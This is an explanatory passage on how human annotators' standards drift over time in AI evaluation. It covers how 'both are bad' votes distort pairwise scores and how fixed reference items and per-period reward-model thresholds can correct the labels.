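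Verdicts can also shift within a much shorter time. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes two people who labelled examples of antithesis in research papers. One of them labelled two batches on different days, and called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first and 10.0% in the second. Because the examples came in random order, such a shift affects comparisons between groups of papers less than it affects the overall rate.

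Pairwise choices avoid much of the problem because both answers are on the screen and the person doesn't need to remember a standard. But if the form includes a "both are bad" button, some rating methods count that vote as half a win for each model. If the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes and the share of votes that are decisive falls from 64% to 50%, its overall score falls from about 61% to 58%. The fitted reward gap shrinks from 0.43 to 0.34, although nobody has changed their mind about which answer is better. Chen and colleagues recommend asking people to choose an answer every time and to say separately whether it is acceptable.

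### Correcting labels with fixed reference items

Comparisons alone can't show whether either answer is good enough, so developers may still need pass-or-fail labels. They can make labels from different periods comparable by including some of the same items each time and measuring how the verdicts on them change. King and Karaiskos (2009) used a similar method for speech in *The Blizzard Challenge 2009*. They included three systems from earlier contests and advised readers to compare a new system's rank relative to these three across years, not its absolute score.

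Chen and colleagues tested whether reference items could correct the absolute verdicts too. They took 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how harsh verdicts were each month, using pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted this from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and "both are bad" verdicts rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After it, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

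The correction worked because most models drifted by similar amounts. This doesn't prove that voters became pickier, since the correction would also remove the effect of harder prompts if they affected all models equally. Saved answers to fixed prompts would be a stricter reference, because the task would stay the same as well as the model.

Suppose people accept 80% of a set of saved answers in January and 70% in December, when they also accept 75% of a new model's answers. Adding back the 10 points puts the new model at 85% by January's standard. But a model with 95% acceptance in December would end up at an impossible 105%. A developer could avoid this by giving each period its own threshold in the reward model:

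P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward − threshold)))

In this formula, the fall from 80% to 70% corresponds to a rise of 0.54 in the threshold. The new model's 75% then becomes 84% by January's standard, and 95% becomes 97%. Chen and colleagues tested only simple subtraction, which worked on Arena partly because the trend was about the same for weak and strong pairs.

The reference items measure how far the standard has moved, but the developer still has to choose which standard to use. They should hold the standard fixed when testing whether a new model is better than an old one. To train an assistant for today's users, they should usually convert older labels to the current standard, because otherwise the reward model will keep giving high scores to answers that people no longer accept.
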